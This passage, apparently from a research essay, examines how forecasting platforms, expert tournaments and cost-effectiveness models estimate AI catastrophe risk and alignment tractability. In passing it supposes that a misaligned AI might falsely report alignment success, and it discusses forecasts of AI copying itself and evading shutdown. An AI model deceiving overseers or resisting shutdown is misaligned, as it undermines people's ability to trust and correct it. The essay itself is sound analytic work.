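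A forecaster maximises her expected score on an extinction question by answering 0%, even if she believes the chance is 90%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score her answer, and if it doesn't, 0% gets the best score. Many people on Metaculus probably answer honestly, since only points are at stake, but nobody can tell how much the incentive lowers the five-years series' estimate of 1%. The incentive is weaker for the control-problem question, because a system that barely passes the weak-AGI tests would be unlikely to kill everyone before Metaculus could score the answers.

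Some questions attract very few forecasters. The one on deaths from infectious disease five years after AGI had 14 in mid-2026. The results can be unsteady, as in Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029...* (2025), where forecasters predict the share of experts who will call the alignment techniques of the day sufficient.

| When | Forecasters | Median forecast of the share |
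|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 14 | 23.6% |
| March 2025 | 25 | 29.8% |
| July 2025 | 33 | 30.6% |
| September 2025 | 35 | 40.6% |
| June 2026 | 37 | 19.8% |

Between the last two dates, the number of forecasters grew by two and the forecast halved. Earlier forecasters may have changed their minds for good reasons, but with only 37 people, a few revisions can be mistaken for a real change in the prospects for alignment.

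Forecasters have much less to gain from being right when a question takes decades to resolve. Metaculus scheduled the question on risk by arrival date to resolve in January 2125, when almost nobody who answered it will be alive. On Manifold, traders' money is also tied up until the question resolves. Someone certain in 2025 that McCluskey's question would resolve "no" could pay 65 for a bet that eventually returns 100. That is a return of about 7% a year if the payment comes in 2031, but under 2% if it comes in 2050. At the lower return, a trader with better uses for the money would not bother to correct a wrong price.

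McCluskey plans to ask three leading AIs for a verdict. In March 2025 he expected to use DeepSeek R1 and the search tool Perplexity, first with Claude and then with GPT-4.5. If alignment has failed by the time he asks, an AI he asks could be misaligned and have a reason to report success, so its verdict would be least reliable in the case that matters most. He will compare the verdicts with human experts' views, which helps. He also expects forecasts of P(doom) to have fallen if the answer is "yes", but those forecasts come from markets that have the same difficulty paying out after a catastrophe.

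A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs. The earliest period in the arrival-date question ended in December 2024 without AGI, so there is no way to check the 50% estimate for that period. McCluskey will cancel all bets if AGI has not arrived by 2050, and Metaculus will resolve the positive-transition question as ambiguous if there is no superintelligence before 2300. Cancelling is the right rule for a conditional bet, because otherwise people would be betting on whether AGI arrives, but it gives them little reason to think hard about a condition they consider unlikely.

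### Proxy questions

One response is to ask about something observable sooner. The closest substitute for "solved" is the 2029 survey of alignment experts. In September 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that more than 54.8% of the experts would call the techniques sufficient, which implies a bit more than a 25% chance that a majority would. On the same platform, the forecast chance that the control problem would be solved was 1%. Much of that difference must come from how each question defines success. Experts might call techniques sufficient for the models of 2029 while expecting them to fail on a superintelligence.

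A question that resolves on survey results also depends on someone running the survey and publishing the results. The creator of Manifold's question on AI Impacts' next survey extended the deadline because the 2024 results had not appeared.

Counting papers is easier. The 2022 essay reported 560 AI safety papers in the year to January 2022, and forecasters on average expected the rate to at least double over five years. Their forecast for ten years was less than twice their forecast for five, which would mean that the field slowed down at some point. The essay suggested that researchers' vocabulary would change, so the search terms would miss their papers. Even an accurate count would measure effort rather than progress, because a thousand papers might not address the hardest part of the problem.

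*AI research program prediction markets* created a market for each of four research programmes after the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for them. In the discussion, people disagreed about whether a programme should have to achieve something important for alignment or for science in general. One participant assumed that nobody would solve alignment in four years and that imperfect indicators would have to do. These markets could help a researcher choose between programmes, but their estimates can't be combined into a chance of solving alignment, because several programmes could do well without solving it.

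The Forecasting Research Institute searched systematically for better proxies. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views about AI risk. They then estimated how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* comes from the institute's work. A "yes" requires developers to have tried to disable a system that cost at least $5 million, after it did something like taking over a bank account or acquiring a large amount of computing power by itself. Such an event would be evidence of a failure of alignment, though a successful shutdown would also be evidence that developers can control such systems. A "no" would be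 equally ambiguous, since it could mean that no AI sought power or that nobody noticed.

Even the best short-term questions may do little to settle disagreements about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that one of its top questions, due to resolve in 2030, would close only about 1.2 points (5%) of the 22.7-point gap between sceptical and concerned forecasters. *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work* argues that the shortage of relevant questions is a bigger problem for now than the quality of the answers. The small effect of the 2030 question supports this, but it may also mean that nothing observable by then would settle much.

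### Panels and scoring people against each other

Another solution is to let people whom forecasters trust decide how a question resolves. *Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council", whose best estimate would settle questions that have no clear test, such as whether AI generated the designs behind at least 15% of new US patents. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a version of the same list, recommends forecasting tournaments for only some questions, and rough calculations or longer research for others. A council could handle the patent question well, because its members would mostly be estimating a quantity. But they would disagree about whether alignment is solved for the same reasons Yudkowsky and Dalrymple do, so the forecast would depend on who was on the council.

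In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested a version with one expert, Shah, and a deadline only weeks away. Shah gave a probability distribution for when at least half of top AGI researchers would understand the main safety concerns and agree that people should not build superintelligent AGI until at least one of those concerns was solved. Other people then offered arguments and tried to predict what his distribution would be after he read them. Ought paid $200 for the most accurate prediction without having to wait for AGI, when a catastrophe might have prevented payment.

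The competition rewarded knowledge of Shah, however. Ethan Perez, who won, assumed that Shah would not move far and estimated the size of each change partly from how many comments argued for it and how many votes they had. This is a sensible way to predict a person's views, but it provides little information about AI. The result was also hard to interpret because Shah raised his probability for "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%, and this category included both AI killing everyone before researchers agreed and AI turning out so benevolent that there had been nothing to worry about.

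Researchers can also score forecasters on how well they predict the rest of the group's answers, a method called intersubjective resolution that gives every question an answer within weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) raises a concern about this method, separately from its main complaint about how the institute words its questions. The two problems make each other worse. College graduates gave a median extinction risk of 5% under one wording and 1 in 15 million under the other. Under either wording, a forecaster would have scored well by guessing the group's answer, and one who had the right probability and knew the group was wrong would have had to give the group's answer instead to get a good score.

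## Why informed forecasters stay far apart

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts and superforecasters together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and gave them incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's estimates in four months of discussion.

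"Extinction" here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. For a lesser catastrophe caused by AI, the median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, still more than a fivefold gap. The groups were closer on short-term questions. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached gold-medal scores in 2025, five years before the experts' date and ten years before the superforecasters'.

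### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for AI risk, or that the wrong experts had been making it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second study that tested these suspicions with 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The study's organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

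The researchers picked people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups is larger than the usual gap between experts and superforecasters. The tournament is a better guide to the usual gap. The second study is useful for seeing what happened when the two sides argued.

The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

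| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median after | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range before | 4% to 65% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Range after | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small shift had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. One of the three went from 60% to 30%.

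### The event and the deadline

Everyone in the collaboration answered the same question with the same deadline, so different meanings of "doom" can't explain the gap between their forecasts. The question also defined existential catastrophe unusually narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under AI rule would not count.

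Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about more broadly defined events and a longer period. Their broadest question covered extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10, whether caused by AI acting on its own or by people misusing it.

| Event caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
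| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Broadening the event shrinks the ratio between the estimates from 167 to less than 5, and extending the deadline brings it close to 1. The gap in percentage points instead grows from 20 to 27 with the broader event, then falls to 10 with the later deadline. Either way, much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will go badly is about when it will and how badly.

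The groups still differ in why they expect trouble, and they disagree most about the risk where alignment matters most. The sceptics' median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, against 12% for the other group, a ratio of 600. For extinction through people misusing AI, the medians were 0.03% and 0.5%, a ratio of about 17. For misuse causing a large fall in well-being, the sceptics gave the higher estimate, 4% against 2%.

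Shared definitions would narrow the spread in published P(doom) figures somewhat, but forecasters would still disagree almost as much about how likely AI itself is to kill everyone this century.

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

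### Speed and government action

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much an estimate can depend on the assumed speed of AI progress. It reports answers given in May and June 2026 by the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also supplied the AGI dates discussed earlier. For slow and rapid scenarios, experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

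| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two people who accept both columns could still disagree about how likely rapid progress is. If one gave it a 10% chance and the other 90%, they would put the risk by 2100 at 2.8% and 9.2%, ignoring intermediate scenarios. Disagreement about speed alone can therefore produce about a threefold difference, and with these figures never more than a fivefold one. The difference would vanish if both people assumed the same scenario. It is too small to explain the gap in the collaboration, or even all of the gap in the tournament. Superforecasters in the tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction when they assumed AGI by 2070. Quadrupling their estimate without that assumption, 0.38%, gives about 1.5%, which is still only half of the experts' 3%, and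 the experts' figure didn't assume AGI.

Superforecasters take AI's dangers seriously. In the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. People who agree about the chance of an event that size can still disagree about whether one will grow into a global disaster. Some panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

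The collaboration suggests that worried people do expect governments to take some action. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the median sceptic gave only 10%. Neither would have changed their estimate of catastrophe if the US introduced that requirement. The concerned group thought stronger action would help a great deal. It would have lowered its estimate of catastrophe to 9% after an enforced international pause of at least six months, but it gave such a pause a 5% chance.

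Forecasters answering the same question can also give different estimates because they assume different amounts of effort. Shah's 2019 figure, for example, assumed no extra work by people focused on the long-term future. Stating these assumptions would remove that source of difference, but forecasters could still disagree, as participants in the collaboration did, about whether the work and laws people actually produce will be good enough.

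### A new technology or a new species

The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned participants started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrives, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans reached them. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was that people would survive alongside something smarter.

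Forecasters' estimates depend partly on which outcome they treat as the default. A concerned participant described the sceptics' method as "default-success", in which they list the things that must go wrong for people to die out, multiply the probabilities, and get a low probability of extinction. The participant said the concerned side instead listed what must go right for people to survive, and got a low probability of survival. Soares and Carlsmith had the same dispute over breaking the future into steps, and no definition of "catastrophe" would resolve it.

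Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise most of the other's arguments, and took this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the cause of the disagreement. But a reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics may have understood the separate claims about AI without seeing how the concerned group combined them.

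Readers also argued about whether the concerned group relies too much on theory. One thought it had to, because there is no precedent for the event it is worried about. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is too weak. The same reader thought safety researchers had more reason to be biased, because being right would make them some of the most important people in history.

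The point about bias is fair, but the forecasting record is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Todd also found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent AI progress the most. But someone can badly misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

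A similar divide appears among AI experts who have never entered a forecasting tournament. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field, who emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Most respondents were academics, and only about a tenth were safety researchers. Field asked how much they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking for probabilities, and found two clusters of beliefs.

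| View of AI | Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable tool | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| Controllable tool | People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Controllable tool | Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% |
| Uncontrollable agent | Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
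| Uncontrollable agent | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

Many people fall between these clusters of answers. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the statement that risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation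 in those answers.

He also randomly gave each participant one of two short texts, either a warning by Stuart Russell or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether learning about the subject changes people's minds, but the collaboration was a much stronger test, and its sceptics hardly changed their minds either.

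### The same evidence, read differently

Ten of the collaboration's participants thought an existential catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four expected no net effect. Both groups were split. Some participants thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

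Forecasters in the 2026 panel disagreed in the same way about a real event, Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. Those who expected governments to restrict a release early took the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected government restrictions to come later argued that a company's voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary. Both sides agree about what Anthropic did, so better definitions would not resolve this disagreement.

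People are often unsure of their own readings, too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. This result covers all the questions the panel had answered, most of which were not about catastrophe, but it still suggests that two experts with different medians may each consider the other's figure quite possible.

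Forecasters give more weight to the judgement of people they trust. Of the collaboration's questions about events by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, these people were the alignment researchers Christiano, Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Shah. If at least three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would go down to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. The sceptics would go up to 1% if the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

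Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that good new evidence had appeared, so this need not be blind deference. But it means that if someone on one side changed their mind, that would do little to persuade the other side.

### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions that might narrow the gap, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030, and collected forecasts on the most promising. In principle, a single question could remove most of the disagreement. Suppose two people both think extinction is 90% likely if some event happens by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. If one gives the event a 1% chance and the other 44%, they now put the risk at about 1% and 40%, but they will nearly agree by 2030, when they know whether the event happened.

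Nobody found a question whose answer was likely to bring the two sides much closer together. The best candidate was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a "yes" would widen the gap from 22.7 points to about 30, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives "yes" a 22% chance, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (The Institute's figure of 1.2 points comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.) Most of the narrowing would come from concerned participants lowering their forecasts after a "no".

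The table gives each group's median estimates of the chance that an event happens by 2030 and the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it does. The groups' starting estimates of catastrophe were about 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if so | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
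| Two AI incidents kill large and growing numbers of people | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

Sceptics wanted to see AI do dangerous things in the real world. Either of the first two events would raise their estimate at least tenfold, but they thought both very unlikely, as their low starting estimate requires. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% today can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal the present one.

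The last row bears most directly on alignment. It concerns the chance that, by 2030, a panel chosen by the concerned group would find that most people who had thought carefully about a solution to alignment agreed that it should work. Both groups put this chance at 5%. Such a finding would almost eliminate the concerned group's worry but leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged, so the sceptics' low figure does not depend on a theoretical solution by then. Several sceptics expected testing, further development and imperfect guardrails to be enough, and others thought that killing everyone is very hard.

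Faster progress in AI may not bring the groups together. When asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, the sceptics put the chance at 20% and the concerned group put it at 10%. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. Even if this meets the question's exact criteria, the median participants' answers imply that their estimates of catastrophe would change only slightly.

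People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned participants were asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if two increasingly deadly AI incidents happened. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of it, with individual answers from 6% to 90%. They also said that most new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them had lowered theirs during the study because of the political response to GPT-4.

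## Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model and its default values for AI misalignment projects

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, published a cost-effectiveness model whose examples include two AI misalignment projects. The default settings for these projects specify marginal tractability, which is how much extra money would change the risk. The team that chose these defaults told users not to rely on them.

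The model is a web tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by DALYs averted per $1,000. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is the loss of one year of healthy life. The model also converts animal suffering to DALYs, reducing it to account for the chance that the animal feels nothing and for how intensely it can feel.

Users enter most inputs as a range of possible values and a probability distribution over that range. The model then runs 150,000 times with values drawn at random from these distributions, the method Froolow used for AI risk. Each run also determines at random whether the project works and whether a catastrophe happens. A project with a 30% chance of failing therefore achieves nothing in about 30% of the runs, instead of achieving 70% of its full value in every run. This gives the same average but also shows users how often their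 money would be wasted.

Rethink Priorities assumes that a project changes existential risk for a few decades and then stops affecting it. The benefit is the additional years of human life if humanity survives that period because of the project. By default, the count stops after a thousand years, but users can extend it to a future in which people settle other stars.

### Chance, size and cost

According to users' comments, the default chance of having no effect is 96.4% for the small AI project and 97.3% for the large one. If a project does have an effect, the effect has a 70% chance of being good. The small project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

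| Result | Small project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the risk | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Lowers the risk | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Raises the risk (backfires) | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The 2.5% is the chance that one project makes a catastrophe less likely by any amount, not the chance that alignment succeeds. By default, if the small project succeeds, it lowers existential risk by between 0.0001 and 0.0055 percentage points. Ignoring backfires, its chance of preventing a catastrophe is therefore between about one in 40 million and one in 720,000.

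A reader objected that $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3% chance of success, and calculated that the large project would lower existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%, for $8 billion to $20 billion. The 3% is the rounded 2.7% chance that the project has any effect, good or bad, and the calculation left out the chance that it backfires.

The 0.6% also looks too high if it means percentage points. With a 1.9% chance of helping, a success would have to remove about 32 points of risk to lower it by 0.6 points on average. Another comment quotes a default of 0.1 to 5 points for a success, without naming the project. If that range belongs to the large project, and a backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good (another default), the expected reduction is at most about 0.08 points:

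(1.9% × 5) − (0.8% × 1.5) ≈ 0.08 percentage points

The reader may have meant 0.6% of the existing risk, since 0.08 points is about 0.6% of a 14% risk. But that requires every success to be at the top of the range.

Finally, the model divides the benefit by the money spent. A success worth 0.1 to 5 points, at $8 billion to $20 billion, removes between 0.005 and 0.6 points per billion dollars. Clatterbuck (2024), a philosopher on the Rethink Priorities team, says in her talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that the usual range for an effective project in surveys of existential-risk researchers is 0.001 to 0.1 points per billion. By that standard, the model's estimate of how much a success achieves is high. Its 2.7% probability is low compared with a scenario in the talk from her colleague Laura Duffy, which gives an existential-risk project a 20% chance of having some effect,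 over seven times as high.

### Where the defaults came from

Rethink Priorities had meant to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but its staff struggled to agree on the values. It instead published team members' best guesses, reached by a process that it said "wasn't always principled or systematic". It asked users to take the defaults lightly and enter their own.

One reader asked why the large project was more likely than the small one to have no effect, since the reader thought more money should raise the chances of both success and backfire. A member of the team agreed and expected to update some of the examples soon. In the figures from users' comments, the chance of no effect is still higher for the large project (97.3%) than for the small one (96.4%).

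The team had reasons for expecting little from money alone. If alignment is very hard, it may not be solved in time however much is spent, and if it is easy, other people will solve it anyway. Even if the difficulty is somewhere in between, developers still have to adopt the solution, which the team thought would be politically very difficult. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the problem is of middling difficulty, a 20% chance that the project then finds a solution nobody else would have found, and a 50% chance that developers use it. The product is 3%, close to the default. Doubling all three gives 24%. The team's reasons support a low number, but they don't establish whether it should be 3% or 24%.

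The team member then conceded that the project should perhaps have a somewhat higher chance of having an impact and a lower chance that the impact is good, because a few billion dollars would probably have some effect, good or bad.

Another reader put very little trust in the defaults after noticing that a project to prevent natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects, even though natural disasters are very unlikely to cause extinction. The team agreed that the defaults deserved very little trust but defended the result. They argued that, over a thousand years, much of the value of such a project comes from preventing smaller disasters that kill many people without ending humanity.

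One critic thought the team underestimated how many users would leave the defaults in place, particularly among the people it most wanted to influence. The team called this fair and suggested offering several sets of defaults, so that users could switch between different people's views.

### Too few samples

Even with perfect inputs, 150,000 runs are too few to give a reliable estimate for the small AI project. The project lowers the risk in about 3,800 runs and raises it in about 1,600. But lowering the risk by 0.0055 percentage points prevents a catastrophe in only about one in 18,000 cases. Even if every success were that large, the expected number of catastrophes prevented in the whole simulation would be 0.2, and about four simulations in five would contain none.

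The few runs that matter can also differ enormously in value. If people spread through space at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so a slightly faster expansion leads to a vastly larger population. One extreme run can then outweigh all the others, and if the project backfired in that run, the simulation's average is negative. The team estimated that a project whose effects are harmful a quarter of the time would get a negative average in about a quarter of simulations. The default harmful share for AI projects is 30%, so about three simulations in ten would have a negative average. The average stabilizes only after billions of runs.

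A reader proposed calculating the small probabilities exactly and using random draws only for the value of the future. The team had considered similar ideas. Michael Dickens, who had worked on the model as a contractor, later wrote code for exact and numerical methods in his spare time, but had not tried running the model on it.

A better calculation would steady the estimate of value per dollar. It would provide no evidence about the 2.7%, which is an input.

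### What the model leaves out

The most heated criticism was about the size of the future. One reader thought that surviving the present dangerous period would be worth the equivalent of 10^70 happy human lives, and that the model undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20. Another replied that a future that large is possible only if the risk of extinction becomes extremely small and stays that way. The first reader answered that even a modest chance of reaching such a low risk leaves most of the value intact.

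Rethink Priorities accepted that it underestimated the far future, but pointed out that users can raise the speed of expansion and the number of people per star. It also thought the exact value mattered little to the choice between causes, because existential-risk work has a huge expected value once the future is large. The choice then depends on whether a donor wants to bet on such a small chance. The dispute doesn't affect the estimated chance that a project helps, which stays at 1.9% even if the value of survival is multiplied by 10^20.

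Two other omissions bear more directly on alignment. The model treats every project's effect on risk as temporary, but a reader pointed out that a project that helped to build an aligned superintelligence could lower the risk permanently. The team suggested setting the risk very low after the next century and treating the project as a small help in reaching that point. The model also leaves out outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI, though it covers extinction and smaller catastrophes. If many takeovers would leave most people alive, as Christiano expects, the model misses much of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

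The model also draws every input independently. Rethink Priorities gave the example that if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where people would have spread quickly through space, the expected value of the work could be massively negative, because those futures have the most value to lose. Similarly, the difficulty of alignment probably affects both the risk and the chance that a project reduces it, so the two should not vary separately. The team agreed that such connections could reverse the model's rankings, but did not know of a specific one it should have included.

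### Backfires and risk aversion

Some donors would accept a lower average result to avoid a bad one, and the model can score projects for them too. One user's run with the default settings gave these scores, in DALYs averted per $1,000:

| Project | Average result | Lowest score under any risk-averse setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken welfare campaign | 719 | 221 |
| Large AI misalignment project | 154 | −56 |
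| Group of biosecurity projects | 132 | 0 |
| Global health charity at GiveWell's funding threshold | 21 | 16 |

On average, the AI project does seven times as well as the global health charity. Under the least favourable setting, it does worse than giving nothing. The averages for AI and biosecurity depend on very few runs, so another simulation could give noticeably different figures.

Clatterbuck distinguishes three attitudes to risk. Donors who most want to avoid the worst outcomes usually favour existential-risk work even more than others do, unless it has a high chance of backfiring. Donors who hate to waste their money or do harm tend to prefer global health, where they can be fairly sure of helping somebody. Donors who dislike betting on unknown probabilities also tend to prefer global health.

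The chance of a backfire matters less to a risk-neutral donor, who cares only about the average outcome. By default, a backfire is 30% as large as a success, so the large AI project reduces expected risk as long as any effect it has is more than 23% likely to be good. If backfires were as large as successes, that threshold would be 50%. If the team changed the defaults in the direction it conceded, to a 10% chance of some effect and a 55% chance that the effect is good, the expected reduction in risk would be two and a half times as large, but the chance of making things worse would rise from 0.8% to 4.5%. That should make the project more attractive to a risk-neutral donor but less attractive to one who is very averse to doing harm.

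Duffy's work, which Clatterbuck summarises, also leaves out the far future and counts only the next 120 to 180 years. Over that period, existential-risk projects that reduce risk by less than about 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars are roughly comparable to malaria nets. Even under the most favourable assumptions, they are only about a hundred times better.

### The 2026 successor

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between causes and a tool called the Donor Compass that lets donors enter their own values. Both use a new model that builds on the 2023 work. The model scores existing funds instead of hypothetical projects. Its AI entry is Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, which supports AI safety work in general, so the model includes no newer figure for alignment research alone.

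Risk attitudes matter even more in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*. It scores the funds for a donor who values future generations but not animals, first by their average results and then with a setting that gives less weight to the most optimistic ones. That setting counts the lowest 97.5% of outcomes in full, then quickly reduces the weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th.

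| Fund | Average result | Distrusting the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

With the 2023 defaults, this setting can change the sign of a project's score. The large AI project helps in only 1.9% of cases. These are all within the top 2.5% of outcomes, so the setting would reduce their weight to less than 3% of its original value on average. Backfires are among the worst outcomes and keep their full weight. If all successes are the same size, the expected good is nearly eight times the expected harm before the adjustment and about a fifth of it afterwards.

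The two scores imply that the AI fund's expected gains and harms are much closer in size than biosecurity's. The setting leaves the harms in place and removes most of the gains, so the harms must be at least roughly as large as the negative score. The average result is positive but about 25 times smaller than that score, so the fund's expected gains can exceed its expected harms by at most about 4%, whereas biosecurity's gains could be more than 20 times its harms. On these figures, a slightly higher chance of backfiring would turn the AI fund's average result negative too.

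Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among the AI, biosecurity and nuclear funds than in its other allocations, because nobody knows how much of the total risk comes from each area. Its *Methodology* adds that the assumptions about how much particular work can reduce these risks are also uncertain.

Some inputs still come from informal sources. To account for AI disrupting work in other cause areas, the team cut the value of all non-AI funds by 40%, a figure it chose after asking several people in AI and cause prioritisation. Raising the cut to 90% would not send much more money to AI, because donors' attitudes to risk would still count against AI projects.

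The new model also lowers each fund's estimated effectiveness as the fund receives more money, but it doesn't distinguish between a lower chance of success and a higher chance of backfiring. An AI fund that had run out of good projects would look the same in the model as one whose extra grants had started to do harm.

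## Tractability figures in career advice and grantmaking

Rethink Priorities' staff guessed the 2.7% in their model. Career advisers and funders have had to guess too, because comparing alignment with other causes requires some view of how much an extra person or dollar would help. They usually express this as the share of the existing risk that doubling the effort would remove, or as the percentage points of risk that a billion dollars would remove.

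### 80,000 Hours' solvability scale

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2017) replaced its qualitative score for how solvable a problem is with a percentage: how much of the problem people would expect to solve if they doubled the resources going into it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the full method, which builds on one from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Roughly, it combines three factors:

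good done per extra person = good done by solving the problem × share solved by a doubling ÷ people already working on it

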